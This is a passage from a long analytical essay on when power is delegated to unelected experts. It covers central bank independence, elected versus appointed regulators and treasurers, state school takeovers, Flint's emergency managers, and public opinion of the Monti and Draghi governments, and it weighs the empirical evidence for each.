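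All of this depends on officials being judged by the goals in their mandate. Alesina and Tabellini assume, for example, that a central banker won't neglect inflation to make a name in international relations. This assumption is reasonable for inflation, which statistical offices publish every month, but much less so for an agency with several vague goals, whose head can choose which one to be known for.

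### When elections lead to worse decisions

Politicians may also avoid a decision they know is right because voters think another is right. Maskin and Tirole study this problem, which they call pandering, in *The Politician and the Judge*. In their model, an official makes two decisions, each between a popular option and an unpopular one, and voters cannot tell which officials share the public's interests. An elected official faces voters after the first decision, while a "judge", meaning any official whom voters cannot remove, makes both.

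Suppose the popular option is right 60% of the time, and 80% of officials share the public's interests and know which option is right. The other 20% prefer the wrong option. If voters don't learn in time whether the first decision was right, the chances of a correct decision are as follows.

| Who decides | First decision | Second decision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 60% | 60% | 60% |
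| An official voters cannot remove | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A politician who mainly wants to stay in office | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| A politician who mainly cares about the decision | 80% | 83% | 82% |

A politician who is desperate to stay in office always picks the popular option first, so voters learn nothing from that choice about whose interests the politician serves. If politicians care more about the decision itself, those who share the public's interests choose the popular option more often than the others do, so voters can remove some of the others by re-electing only those who chose it. The improvement in this example is small, from 80% to 82%.

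Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials should not face election when the public knows little about the question, finding the answer takes extensive research, and the results are slow to appear. They also favour unelected officials when a majority is likely to seriously harm a minority. But they would leave the most important decisions to elected politicians, who are more likely to risk their jobs to make the right decision when it matters a great deal, and they would give unelected officials less discretion than elected ones.

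Interest rate policy meets the conditions for independence rather well, since it is technical and a change in rates takes a year or more to affect inflation. But it is also extremely important, which by Maskin and Tirole's reasoning is an argument against independence. A narrow mandate is a sensible compromise, because it leaves the most important choice, how much inflation to aim for, to elected politicians.

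### Delegation as insurance

These theories are mostly about what would be good for society. In an article for ProMarket, Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer explain why a majority might give power away for selfish reasons. In their model, a majority that fears losing the next election hands a policy to experts so that its opponents cannot do as they like with it.

They illustrate the conflict with 100 voters. Policy A is worth 11 to each of 60 voters and nothing to the other 40. Policy B is worth 10 to everybody. The majority would choose A, for a total of 660, while experts who want the greatest total benefit would choose B, for a total of 1,000. Now suppose the 60 might lose power to a new majority that would leave them with nothing. Delegating to the experts guarantees each of them 10, whereas keeping control gives them 11 if they stay in power and nothing if they don't. Delegating is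 better for them on average if their chance of losing power is more than one in eleven, or about 9%.

Delegation can last if power changes hands often and the experts' decisions don't always favour the same side, because every majority then has a reason to keep the experts in place. A group that expects to stay in power for a long time will not delegate. Delegation is unstable when the experts' decisions keep helping the same side, because that side delegates whenever it is in power and the other side takes the authority back when it takes office.

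UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw* applies this to Germany's debt brake, a constitutional rule from 2009 that limits federal borrowing to 0.35% of national income. The Social Democrats and Christian Democrats both supported it at first. In late 2023 the Constitutional Court interpreted the rule strictly, which wrecked the government's budget. Centre-left parties then pressed for reform, after seeing that the rule would keep favouring their opponents.

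The model helps explain why delegation provokes a backlash even when experts do their job well. Its weakness is the assumption that experts always seek the greatest benefit for everybody, which Gratton and Edenhofer themselves call idealised. It also does not fit every case of central bank independence. Britain's Labour government gave the Bank of England control over interest rates in May 1997, days after winning a majority of 179 seats. With a majority that large, it had little reason to insure itself against losing power, and was probably trying to convince investors that it would keep inflation low.

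### Independence and inflation

Discussions of the evidence usually start with a 1993 paper by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, which compared rich countries. It found lower and steadier inflation where central banks were more independent, with no sign that growth or unemployment was worse. Independence therefore seemed to have no downside. This was better than Rogoff's theory had predicted, since under that theory a strict central banker should make employment less stable.

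Public opinion may confound the comparison. Germans had lived through hyperinflation in the 1920s, and a public that fears inflation may both insist on an independent central bank and punish any politician who lets prices rise. If so, Germany might have had low inflation with any kind of central bank. The economist Adam Posen made a similar argument in the 1990s, stressing the political influence of the financial sector. Kaplan found that past hyperinflation was associated with a larger improvement in Latin American budgets than a minister's training was, which gives the objection some indirect support.

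Later researchers have tried to address this problem by recording when each country changed its central bank law. Davide Romelli, and Carolina Garriga with Cesar Rodriguez, have built or used indices that score these laws from year to year. Researchers can use this data to compare a country with itself before and after a reform, which rules out a lasting national dislike of inflation as the explanation.

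*The Credibility Premium* (Alter, Bersch and colleagues, 2026), an IMF study, scores central bank independence from 0 to 1 in up to 137 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2024. An increase of 0.1 was associated with inflation about 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points lower, after allowing for past inflation and other conditions. Inflation was also slightly steadier in most versions of the analysis. The same increase was associated with a fall of 0.06 to 0.11 in a measure of volatility that averages about 1.

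This is better evidence than a comparison of Germany with Italy, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because comparing a country with itself over time controls only for attitudes that stay the same. A country may reform its central bank just when its voters lose patience with inflation. The change in public opinion would then explain both the new law and the lower inflation.

The indices also measure laws, not practice. Alter and colleagues note that Egypt's central bank follows a very different path in Romelli's index than in Garriga's, although both describe the same laws. A government can replace an uncooperative governor without changing the law. Alter and colleagues cite Bolhuis and others, who found that politically motivated changes of governor raised both inflation and inflation expectations. That result is important because it concerns actual political control, and it agrees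 with the studies of laws.

Central bank independence probably lowers inflation, particularly in countries where governments would otherwise print money to pay their bills. The size of the effect is much less certain.

### Independence and government borrowing

If investors trust a central bank to keep inflation low, they should accept a lower interest rate on government bonds in the country's own currency. Alter and colleagues tested this in 40 emerging and developing countries. Between 2010 and 2020, a 0.1 increase in central bank independence was associated with five-year bond yields that were 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points lower. Yields in their data averaged 8.9%.

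The result does not hold up well when Alter and colleagues extend the period to 2005–2024, which includes the global financial crisis and the whole pandemic. Three of the four main estimates change sign, and none of those three is statistically distinguishable from zero. For countries in sub-Saharan Africa, the extra effect of independence switches from a large reduction in yields to a large increase. Alter and colleagues argue that worldwide panic masks differences between national institutions during a crisis. That may be right, but they also dropped the controls for each separate year when they extended the period, which could also explain the change. Even in the calmer period, the estimate becomes very imprecise when they use Romelli's index instead of Garriga's.

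An independent central bank seems to lower yields mainly in calm years, whereas Alexiadou and colleagues found that appointing a technocrat as finance minister in Europe lowered them only in a crisis. The two studies cover different countries, so the contrast may be partly accidental, but it makes sense. Frightened lenders can learn something new about a government's intentions when it appoints a minister, but they already know about a central bank law that has been in force for years.

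The measures of independence in these studies also include rules that constrain the central bank. Half of the weight in the main index goes to legal limits on lending to the government, which restrict the bank as much as they free it. When Alter and colleagues examined the parts of the index separately, limits on lending, a clear goal of price stability and protection for the governor were each associated with significantly lower yields. The association for the bank's authority over policy was not significant, although the estimate was only a little smaller than the one for clear goals. The benefits of independence may therefore come as much from fixed rules as from expert judgement.

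### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Independent central banks had their worst failure in a generation after the pandemic. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank both aimed for 2% inflation, but it reached 9.1% in the United States in June 2022 and 10.6% in the euro area that October. Both banks had at first expected inflation to fall on its own. The Federal Reserve did not start raising interest rates until March 2022, and the European Central Bank waited until July.

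Time inconsistency is a poor explanation for this inflation. In Barro and Gordon's model, inflation is high because policymakers are tempted to cause it and everyone knows they are. In 2021, however, the banks were free to raise rates but misjudged the need to. Supply shortages and the war in Ukraine pushed up prices, government spending added to demand, and forecasters at many central banks underestimated how long the effects would last. This was a failure of expertise, and independence does not protect against that. Independence may even have made the error harder to correct, since politicians worried about prices could not order the banks to act sooner, although few were asking for higher interest rates.

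Some of the inflation was also what Rogoff's theory recommends. After a shock to energy supplies, a central bank would have had to cause a deep recession to keep inflation at 2% throughout. Arguably, the banks were right to let some inflation through but waited too long to act.

The next stage was better evidence for independence. Both banks raised rates sharply even though this made mortgages and government debt more expensive. By December 2023 inflation was down to 3.4% in the United States and 2.9% in the euro area, and unemployment was still low. Falling energy prices and recovering supply chains helped. But bringing inflation down is usually more painful when people have stopped believing that it will fall, and in these economies people mostly still believed it would.

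Turkey shows what can happen when politicians control a central bank. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, removed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. In late 2021, as inflation was rising, the bank cut its main rate from 19% to 14%. The currency fell steeply, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Most elected governments would not have gone so far.

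Alter and colleagues found almost the same link between independence and inflation when they left out the years after 2019, so the inflation surge does not seem to have overturned the earlier evidence, at least for emerging and developing countries. But the surge did weaken the claim that independent experts can be relied on to keep inflation low. The evidence still supports the more modest claim that independent banks can make serious mistakes but are better placed than governments to take unpopular steps to correct them.

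### Who gains and who loses from monetary policy

Central bank independence is easiest to defend if monetary policy is a technical matter with little effect on who gets what, which critics dispute. When a central bank cuts interest rates, houses and shares tend to rise in price, which helps people who already own them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Central Bank kept rates very low and bought large amounts of bonds, and UNSW BusinessThink reports growing criticism that asset owners gained most. It cites research by Andersen, Johannesen, Jørgensen and Peydró, who found that monetary policy had benefited the rich more than the poor. If so, independence is harder to justify under Alesina and Tabellini's criteria, which favor politicians for policies with far-reaching effects on distribution.

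Defenders of independence reply that low interest rates also save jobs, and that people on low incomes are often the first to lose theirs in a recession. A central bank that kept rates high to hold down share prices could leave poorer households worse off, even if it narrowed the gap between them and the rich. High inflation also harms people, especially those with few assets that keep up with prices. A central bank has essentially one instrument, the interest rate, which it cannot set differently for rich and poor. Parliament can change taxes and benefits, so it is much better placed to correct any unfairness.

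This is a good reason not to ask central banks to reduce inequality. It is less convincing as a defence of the results, because it assumes that elected governments will compensate those who lose. After 2010 many European governments were cutting benefits while the European Central Bank's policies were raising the value of property. Nobody was responsible for the combined effect, because the bank could say that distribution was up to the governments, which could reply that they did not set interest rates.

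Who gains and who loses from an agency's decisions also affects whether its independence lasts. Gratton and Edenhofer argue that people will tolerate an agency that disappoints them in some years and helps them in others. But if the same people lose every time and no government compensates them, they have good reason to vote for a party that promises to take away the agency's power.

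## Appointed and elected officials compared in cities, utilities and schools

Elected and appointed officials are easier to compare in local government than in national government, because a country has only one cabinet and one central bank at a time. The United States and Italy have thousands of towns, school districts and utilities that do similar work under similar laws, some run by elected officials and others by appointed ones. Studies of expert cabinets have only a handful of cases, whereas a single study of Italian mayors covers more than 8,000 municipalities.

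Large samples don't by themselves remove the selection problem, because a city in trouble, like a country in trouble, may be more likely to call in an expert. The best local studies use places where something close to chance decided whether an official was appointed or elected. If one town votes 51 to 49 to appoint its treasurer and a similar town rejects the change by the same margin, the two probably differ in little else, so a later gap in their finances is good evidence about the effect of appointing a treasurer. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Applying the results to national government still requires an inference, because a treasurer or school superintendent has a much narrower job than a prime minister.

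### Regulators and the price of electricity

American states regulate what private electricity companies may charge. Politicians usually appoint the regulators, but in some states voters elect them. Fourteen states elected their regulators in 1960 and eleven did in 1997 (Besley 2002, *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*).

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that electing regulators separately makes a difference even though the politicians who would otherwise appoint them also face voters. Their reason is that a vote for governor is a vote on many issues at once. Suppose a regulator friendly to the electricity company would add $60 a year to each household's bill. Few people would change their vote for governor over $60 when taxes and crime are also at stake. The company's shareholders might, and they can also give money to a campaign. A candidate for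 governor therefore gains by promising the company a sympathetic regulator and loses almost no votes. When the regulator is elected separately, voters are judging mainly electricity prices, so candidates win by siding with customers.

An early version of a study by Besley and Coate, summarised by Besley, compared electricity prices in 40 US states that kept the same method of choosing regulators from 1960 to 1997. It found that, after allowing for costs and other differences, households in states that elected regulators paid about $60 a year less, at 1992 prices, than those in states that appointed them. Elected regulators also let companies pass on less of any change in their costs to customers. Other researchers found lower telephone rates under elected commissioners and weaker credit ratings for the electricity companies they regulated.

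However, none of the 40 states switched method, so the study compares different states rather than the same state before and after a change. A lasting difference between them, such as a stronger tradition of distrusting big companies, could explain both the elections and the low prices. Besley accepts that economists still understand little about why states choose one method or the other.

States with elected regulators also had more power cuts between 1984 and 1997, and their cheaper electricity may have contributed. This looks like time inconsistency again, because a regulator who needs votes is tempted to hold prices down once a power station is built, and companies that expect this will invest less. The economist Werner Troesken found that American cities had the same difficulty with gas companies a century ago. He also found that handing regulation to the states made it easier for cities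 to attract private capital, because the companies trusted state regulators more than local ones.

Besley calls the evidence on investment suggestive but still thinks electing regulators deserves serious consideration. Nobody has worked out whether saving $60 a year was worth the extra power cuts. Electing regulators seems to help today's customers, while appointing them seems to help shareholders and perhaps customers twenty years from now.

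### City treasurers and the cost of borrowing

A city treasurer's work is far less political. The treasurer doesn't decide how much the city borrows or how it spends the money, but manages the debt afterwards, and everyone except the lenders wants that debt to cost little.

Many smaller California cities began with elected treasurers and can switch to appointed ones if voters approve. Whalley (2010), in *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers*, studied 36 referendums on making this switch, ten of which passed, in 31 cities between 1995 and 2006. Cities with elected treasurers paid over 15% more to borrow, but they were also poorer and had more debt, which would make lenders cautious however the treasurer was chosen. Whalley therefore estimated the difference in borrowing costs between cities where a referendum barely passed and cities where one barely failed.

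Appointment cut borrowing costs by 19% or 23%, depending on how the calculation allows for the share of votes in favour. A 19% cut would lower a 5% interest rate to about 4%. Cities saved an average of about $250,000 a year each, or $8 per resident. In the years before the vote, borrowing costs showed no such difference between cities on either side of the line, which suggests that the cities were alike. The published version, *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (Whalley, 2013), puts the saving at 19% to 31%.

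Most of the savings came from refinancing. As with a mortgage, a borrower who watches the market can replace an expensive loan when rates fall. In 2008 the cities that had switched were paying less on debts from before their referendums, because they had paid off the most expensive ones early. They were not paying less on new borrowing. This makes the result a weaker guide to the long run, since a new treasurer can replace a predecessor's expensive loans only once. The result also rests on just ten cities that switched, although Whalley used the other referendums for comparison.

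Almost any resident without a criminal conviction can run for treasurer, whereas a city council that appoints one can require a degree in business or public policy. Whalley tried to collect the treasurers' qualifications, but the cities' records were too incomplete to show whether training explained the savings. Insulation from politicians is an unlikely explanation, because the elected council picks the appointed treasurer, whose career depends on pleasing the city's management. The result therefore supports using experts, but not removing them from the control of elected politicians.

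### State takeovers of school districts

Locally elected boards run most American school districts. When a district gets into serious trouble, many states can take away the board's powers and appoint their own managers. In *Do state takeovers of school districts work?*, Schueler, Lyon and Bleiberg (2023) count 139 takeovers in three decades. States cited money problems in 68% of them and poor academic results in 46%, sometimes citing both. These managers are not always education experts, so a takeover is partly a transfer of power from local politicians to state ones.

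Schueler and Bleiberg's *Evaluating Education Governance* examined the 35 state takeovers of school districts between 2011 and 2016, using test scores adjusted to be comparable across states. On average, results improved no more in these districts than in districts that kept their elected boards. Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don’t get a boost from state takeovers, study shows* reported that English scores dipped in the first few years, that this effect had gone by the fourth, and that maths scores showed no clear effect.

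The effects of takeovers varied widely around the average. Takeovers did the most harm in districts that had been doing relatively well. They also tended to harm majority-Black districts and help majority-Latino ones. The political scientist Domingo Morel found that takeovers left majority-Black communities with fewer Black elected officials, while Latino communities often gained representation. Schueler and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the difference in effects, which is plausible but untested. New Orleans and Lawrence, Massachusetts, both raised achievement under state control, using very different methods. Results may vary so much because a takeover changes who makes the decisions without settling what they should decide.

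Takeovers had better financial results. *Does Centralization Promote Fiscal Health?* (Lyon, Bleiberg and Schueler, 2022) found that takeovers from 1990 to 2019 raised yearly spending by about $2,000 per pupil after five years and improved the districts' finances. But the money came mostly from the state and went toward debt and employee benefits, and state help with debt will make a district's finances look healthier under almost any management.

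Texas has recently taken over more school districts than any other state. Under a 2015 law, if a school gets five failing grades in a row, the state education commissioner must either close it or replace the whole district's board. Seven districts have lost their elected leaders since 2023, according to *Texas public school takeovers* (Dey, 2026). The largest is Houston, which the state took over after Wheatley High School failed seven times in a row. The new superintendent, Mike Miles, introduced scripted lessons and pay linked to performance.

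The district told K-12 Dive that by August 2026 Wheatley had an A and the number of schools rated D or F had fallen from 120 to 13. These gains are striking, but there is no comparison group. The district's overall grade is a B, the same as in 2022, before the takeover, though Texas has since changed how it calculates grades. Schafler reports in *UH Report Finds Houston ISD Enrollment Decline Accelerated After State Takeover* that more than 13,000 pupils left in the first two years and that teacher turnover rose. If weaker pupils were more likely to leave, scores would have risen without anybody learning more. If stronger pupils were more likely to leave, the grades understate the improvement.

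Good results seem to win people over. Heller and Francis (2024), in *Information, Student Achievement, and Preferences for State Control in Education*, surveyed 497 Texans and found that telling some of them about the early gains raised their support for the takeover by half a standard deviation, a large effect for a piece of information. That support may not be enough to save the policy. Gina Hinojosa, who made opposing takeovers a main theme of her campaign, won the election for governor in November 2026. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Gina Hinojosa signals plan to roll back Texas school takeovers as governor* that she has promised to start returning schools to local control when she takes office in January.

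### Flint under emergency managers

The worst failure of an appointed local government in recent American history happened in Flint, Michigan, a majority-Black city of nearly 100,000 people. Michigan law let the governor put an emergency manager in charge of a city that was running out of money. The manager took over the powers of the mayor and council and could cut spending, sell property and rewrite contracts. Voters repealed one version of the law in November 2012, but the legislature passed a similar one the next month with spending attached, which protected it from another referendum under the state constitution. Four men served as Flint's emergency manager between December 2011 and April 2015.

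Flint had bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit for decades. In March 2013 the city council voted 7 to 1 to join a new regional pipeline that would bring water from the same lake more cheaply. The pipeline would not be ready for years, and the council never voted on what water the city should use in the meantime. The emergency managers chose water from the Flint River, treated at the city's own ageing plant, and made the switch in April 2014.

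River water was more corrosive than lake water, and many of Flint's old pipes contained lead. Detroit had added a chemical that coats the inside of pipes and keeps lead out of the water. Federal rules required Flint to continue the treatment, but the state's environment department misread them and told the city that it could monitor the water for a year before deciding whether to treat it. The city did not add the chemical, and lead began to dissolve into the supply.

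Warnings came early and from many sources. Eight days before the switch, Michael Glasgow, who supervised water quality at the plant, wrote to the environment department that the plant wasn't ready. Within weeks of the switch, residents complained of brown, foul-smelling water. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it was corroding metal parts. The same month, two of Governor Rick Snyder's legal advisers proposed going back to Detroit's water, without success. Detroit offered to reconnect the city in January 2015, but the emergency manager, Gerald Ambrose, declined. In March the council voted 7 to 1 to return to Detroit's water. Ambrose called the vote "incomprehensible", citing the expense, and overruled it.

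Flint returned to Detroit's water supply in October 2015, after outside researchers found lead in the water and in children's blood. The paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha found that the share of young children with high blood lead levels had risen from 2.4% to 4.9% since the switch to river water. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in the area over the same period killed at least 12 people. The switch was supposed to save the city about $5 million. In 2021 a judge approved a $626 million settlement with residents, nearly all of it paid by the state.

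In March 2016, a task force appointed by Snyder placed the main responsibility on the state environment department, which had got the rules wrong and then dismissed people who pointed this out. It also criticised the state health department for failing to act on its own data about lead, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency for hesitating to enforce the law. The task force found that emergency managers, not local elected officials, had chosen the river. It added that managers brought in to repair a city's finances often lack the expertise to run its other services.

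An elected government would probably have left out the treatment too, because the environment department would have given a mayor the same wrong advice. An elected council under the same financial pressure might also have chosen the river. The clearest harm from the appointment itself came later, when Ambrose refused to switch back. Flint's elected council wanted to leave the river in March 2015, and people drank the water for another seven months. The councillors were right to want to leave, though they didn't know about the lead, which was the most important reason. They were responding to residents who were angry about the smell, the colour and earlier contamination with bacteria. Complaints like these are crude information, but the council responded to them, and the manager did not have to.

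The same law had a better result in Detroit. The emergency manager, Kevyn Orr, took the city through the largest municipal bankruptcy in American history in under two years and cut its debt by about $7 billion. Orr was a bankruptcy lawyer, so the job matched his expertise, and a federal judge had to approve the plan.

### Commissioners in Italian towns

Since 1991 Italy's national government has also been able to dismiss a town council that the mafia has infiltrated and appoint commissioners to replace it, usually for a year or two. A 2014 paper by Antonio Acconcia, Giancarlo Corsetti and Saverio Simonelli found that local public investment fell sharply when the commissioners arrived, and that each euro of lost spending reduced output in the surrounding province by about €1.50.

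The economists used the dismissals to measure what spending cuts do to an economy, not to judge how well the commissioners governed. Some of the investment that stopped had presumably been going to mafia-linked firms, which the dismissals were meant to prevent. But the commissioners seem to have found it easier to halt projects than to start honest ones, and the town lost the work whether or not the firms involved had mafia links. We can't conclude much about ordinary towns from this, because the commissioners replaced councils under mafia influence, which are unusually bad elected governments.

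### Which tasks appointment suited

Managing a city's debt fits Alesina and Tabellini's criteria for delegating to officials very well, and it is the task with the strongest evidence that appointment helped. Setting electricity prices is just as technical, but it also involves deciding who pays for power stations, and the choice between electing and appointing officials mostly changed that decision.

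Schools fit this pattern less well. On average, appointed managers missed the target that test scores gave them, even though having a clear target ought to suit them. One likely reason is that the knowledge needed to improve a school is spread among its teachers and parents, much as knowledge of Italy's *esodati* was spread among employers and unions. A manager from the state capital may know more than they do about education in general but less about why their school is failing.

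Flint shows a danger that doesn't appear in the averages. The state appointed managers to balance the city's budget, but their powers covered everything the city did, including its drinking water. An agency with one goal and one policy instrument can do only limited damage outside its field, but a manager with one goal and such broad powers can sacrifice anything that doesn't appear in the accounts. Flint's managers answered to a state government that was watching those accounts.

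### Professional staff and better-paid politicians

Places that want competent government can have both politicians and experts. Most towns have an elected mayor who relies on permanent professional staff. This works only if the mayor is willing to keep staff who sometimes say no.

Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, in *A Costly Commitment*, tested what happens when that willingness is missing. They argue that voters who distrust politicians prefer simple promises that are easy to check. In their account, a populist mayor elected on such a promise has little reason to want an official who says the town can't afford to carry it out. Using Italian municipal data from 1998 to 2020, they compared towns where a populist candidate had narrowly won with towns where one had narrowly lost.

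Electing a populist mayor raised turnover among top officials by 50% compared with the average, and the recorded reasons for the departures show that mayors were pushing people out. The share of officials with a university degree fell by 13.1 percentage points, the share of public contracts that ran over budget rose by 5.3 points, and towns repaid less of their debt. This is strong evidence that populist mayors make local government worse. The evidence about why is weaker, because comparing elections can't show whether the overruns came from losing the experts or from the promises themselves. The definition of populist is also broad, covering Berlusconi's party until 2018 as well as the League and the Five Star Movement.

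Another approach is to attract better politicians. Under Italian law, once a town reaches 5,000 residents, the mayor's pay rises by almost a third and the pay of other cabinet members almost quadruples. Boffa, Mollisi and Ponzetto (2023), in *Do Incompetent Politicians Breed Populist Voters?*, compared administrations elected from 2013 to 2017 in towns just above and just below that threshold. In the towns above it, the share of cabinet members with a college education was 5 percentage points higher. Those towns also recycled 4 percentage points more of their waste without spending more.

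In regional, national and European elections, the Five Star Movement's vote averaged 23%, but it was 2 to 3 percentage points lower in the better-paying towns. Although these elections were for much higher offices, the quality of town government seems to have affected how people felt about politicians in general. The gains are modest, and running a town of 5,000 is very different from running a finance ministry in a debt crisis. But higher pay improved results while leaving voters in charge, which none of the appointments did.

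There is good evidence from Italy that poor local government turns voters towards populists, and that populists in office drive out the officials who might have improved it. These two findings may form a cycle, but nobody has followed the same towns through all of it, and Boffa and colleagues measured support for only one of the six parties that Bellodi and colleagues counted as populist.

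## How public support for expert government rises and falls

Garzia and Karremans found that Italy's unelected prime ministers Monti and Draghi started their terms with higher public trust ratings than any other Italian prime minister between 1991 and 2021. Monti lost this goodwill within months. At the next election after each government, a party that had never supported it made a breakthrough. The argument for handing power to experts assumes that governments can manage the loss of legitimacy, so it matters why public support fell.

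### Record approval at the start

Support for Monti and Draghi crossed party lines. The Northern League and Italy of Values, a small anti-corruption party, stayed out of Monti's parliamentary majority, but more of their voters supported his government than took any other view. The same was true of voters for the Five Star Movement, which had no seats in parliament yet. A decade later, Brothers of Italy was the only large party to oppose Draghi. Its voters were, if anything, more favourable to his government than those of the Five Star Movement, which had ministers in the cabinet.

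*Technocracy, Trust and Democracy* (Merler, 2019) treated Monti's appointment as a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researcher's control separates people into groups that should otherwise be alike. Merler saw reasons why the appointment could either raise or lower satisfaction with democracy. Italians had lost some of their say in who governed them, which should lower it, but they could also expect a more effective government, which should raise it. According to *Do technocrats boost the acceptance of policy proposals among the citizenry?* (Vittori, Paulis and colleagues, 2022), Merler found that the appointment coincided with greater satisfaction with democracy and more optimism about the economy.

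So Italians do not seem to have felt that an unelected cabinet was taking away their democracy. But Berlusconi resigned on the same day that the president asked Monti to form a government, and relief at Berlusconi's departure could have had the same effect. A comparison around the date of an appointment also captures only the first reaction, before the government has made any cuts.

### Why voters like experts, and what they want them to do

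Vittori and colleagues tested whether people find a policy more acceptable when it is attributed to an expert. In the summer of 2021, under Draghi, they asked 5,003 Italians to score five proposals from 0 to 10. One was to improve online public services, which hardly anyone opposes. Two were right-wing proposals, a tax cut for the self-employed and tighter entry rules for asylum seekers. Two were left-wing proposals, a higher wealth tax on the richest 7% and easier citizenship for people born in Italy to immigrant parents. Some respondents read that a technocrat in Draghi's cabinet was planning the measure, and others read that it came from the leader of a coalition party.

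On average, proposals scored half a point higher when they were attributed to a technocrat rather than a party leader. The online services proposal averaged 8.0 under the technocrat's name and between 6.9 and 7.5 under the names of the party leaders. For the citizenship proposal, the gap was only 0.2 or 0.3 points.

The gain came from people who were inclined to disagree with a policy, while those who already liked it responded about the same whoever proposed it. For the right-wing proposals, the gain was largest among the most left-wing respondents and shrank by 0.23 points with each step to the right, until there was no detectable difference. The left-wing proposals showed the reverse pattern, though more weakly.

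This could make technocrats useful for passing policies that divide voters, but the experiment compared them with party leaders whom many respondents disliked. A left-wing voter may have rated the asylum proposal lower because it came from a right-wing leader, rather than higher because it came from Marta Cartabia, the justice minister. A version that named nobody would have helped separate these two effects. Vittori and colleagues also point out that none of the proposals would have hurt most people's finances, so it is unclear whether technocrats could win support for a wage freeze or deep benefit cuts, the kind of measures for which Monti needed support.

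Technocrats combine expertise with independence from parties. *Why do people like technocrats?* (Marlier, Kaltenegger and Ennser-Jedenastik, 2025) tests the two separately, using a survey of 3,072 Austrians in October 2022. The survey described invented ministers who either belonged to no party or were long-standing members of the conservative People's Party. Some had relevant experience, such as running a school before becoming education minister, while others had been office clerks. Except for People's Party supporters, respondents thought that party members knew less about their subject than independents with the same career. But respondents expected the party members to win more support for a reform from the governing parties and the regions. Voters therefore seem to understand that ministers without a party find it harder to win support for reforms, as Monti did when taxi drivers and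 pharmacists appealed to their allies in parliament.

People also distinguish between the stages of a decision. In 2017, the political scientist Eri Bertsou surveyed 7,357 people in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Italy and Greece. Each person chose between two ways of making policy on a single issue. These varied at random in who would design the policy, who would make the final decision and who would carry it out.

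| Stage | Experts compared with elected politicians, all issues | Experts compared with elected politicians, climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy | 9 points more likely to be chosen | 18 points more likely |
| Making the final decision | No detectable difference | 7.5 points more likely |
| Carrying it out | 9 points more likely | 18 points more likely |

Respondents were also about 5 points more likely to choose a process if a referendum made the final decision instead of parliament. Polish respondents preferred members of parliament to experts for that decision by 8 points. Most respondents wanted experts to prepare and implement policy, but they did not generally want experts to replace parliament in making the final decision. An expert cabinet that proposes bills to parliament is fairly close to this arrangement, at least on paper. Monti's emergency decrees were further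 from it because they took effect before parliament voted.

Broad survey questions about whether experts should make decisions instead of governments hide this distinction, and Bertsou thinks they considerably overstate support for outright rule by experts. Vittori and Paulis (2024) analysed answers from about 145,000 people in 58 countries over 30 years and found a general leaning towards government by experts. It came largely from people with little interest or trust in politics, and from people who valued social order and control. Some of this support may therefore be a complaint about politicians, and an expert government may lose it once it starts making unpopular decisions.

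### Monti's fall and Draghi's slower decline

Monti's ratings began to drop after 5 December 2011, when the government presented Save Italy, its package of tax rises and pension cuts. Culpepper reports that approval of the government fell by 16 points between November and December. Polls that Garzia and Karremans collected show that fewer than half of Italians trusted Monti by March 2012, and trust mostly stayed below half until he resigned in December.

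Lenders and citizens judged the government differently. The bond spread fell sharply in Monti's first months, but by May 2012 Italian consumers were less confident about the economy than at any time since the index began in 2001, and their confidence hardly recovered that year. The government had made its own borrowing cheaper, but few households could feel the benefit, whereas they immediately noticed higher petrol prices and having to wait longer for their pensions. The dispute over the *esodati*, the workers whom the pension reform had left with neither a wage nor a pension, also peaked in May. Their treatment damaged the government's reputation for competence, which was its main justification for holding office.

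Some of Monti's policies were also unpopular. In a poll, 67% of Italians opposed the plan to make it easier to dismiss workers, and 29% supported it. Younger people answered much as older people did, although fewer of them had the secure jobs that the existing law protected.

Italians' trust in Monti fell, but in November 2012 *The most popular technocrat in Europe* (Wojewoda, 2012) reported that they still trusted him more than they trusted elected politicians. Even so, most did not vote for him three months later, when the centrist coalition he led won 10.6% of the vote.

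Draghi kept public support for much longer than Monti, who had lost the trust of a majority in about four months. Spiked's *The fall of Mario Draghi* (2022) cites Tecné polls that put Draghi's support at 61% in March 2022 and 52% in July, his seventeenth month in office, when inflation was at its highest since 1986. The pollsters may not have asked the same question about both men, but the difference is large. Garzia and Karremans had predicted something like it in early 2021, since Draghi did not have to impose cuts like Monti's. They attribute Monti's decline mainly to his policies, not to his being a technocrat.

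### How the parties did at the next elections

In Greece, the two largest parties, the Socialists and New Democracy, together won 77% of the vote in 2009. In May 2012, after both had supported Papademos for six months, they won 32%. The Socialists fell from 44% to 13%, but polls had already shown them far below their 2009 result before Papademos took office. New Democracy's fall from 33% to 19% is more revealing, because the party had been in opposition until it joined his government. Panos Kammenos, whom New Democracy had expelled for voting against that government, founded his own party and won nearly 11%. Syriza, which opposed the loan conditions, rose from 5% to 17%, and the neo-Nazi Golden Dawn entered parliament with 7%.

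No party could form a government, so Greeks voted again in June. After a campaign about whether Greece would stay in the euro, New Democracy recovered to 30% of the vote, ahead of Syriza on 27%.

In Italy, Berlusconi's party and the Democratic Party together won 71% of the vote in 2008 but only 47% in February 2013. The Five Star Movement, led by the comedian Beppe Grillo, campaigned against both parties and Monti's record. Most polls had put it below 5% when Monti took office, but it won about 25% in 2013, its first general election.

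The Northern League and Italy of Values both opposed Monti and still lost support. The League's share of the vote fell from 8% to 4%, and Italy of Values lost all its seats. The League had governed with Berlusconi until the crisis and then had a scandal over its party funds, so it was poorly placed to attract protest votes. Voters who wanted to punish the whole political class were more likely to choose a party that had never been part of it.

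Italy's 2022 election looks like the clearest case of a backlash against an expert government. Brothers of Italy rose from 4% of the vote in 2018 to 26%, and its leader, Giorgia Meloni, became prime minister. *A disaffected right wing conflicted Italy* notes that practically every other party had been in Draghi's coalition, and cites the political scientist Ilvo Diamanti, who thinks many Italians either voted against something or did not vote.

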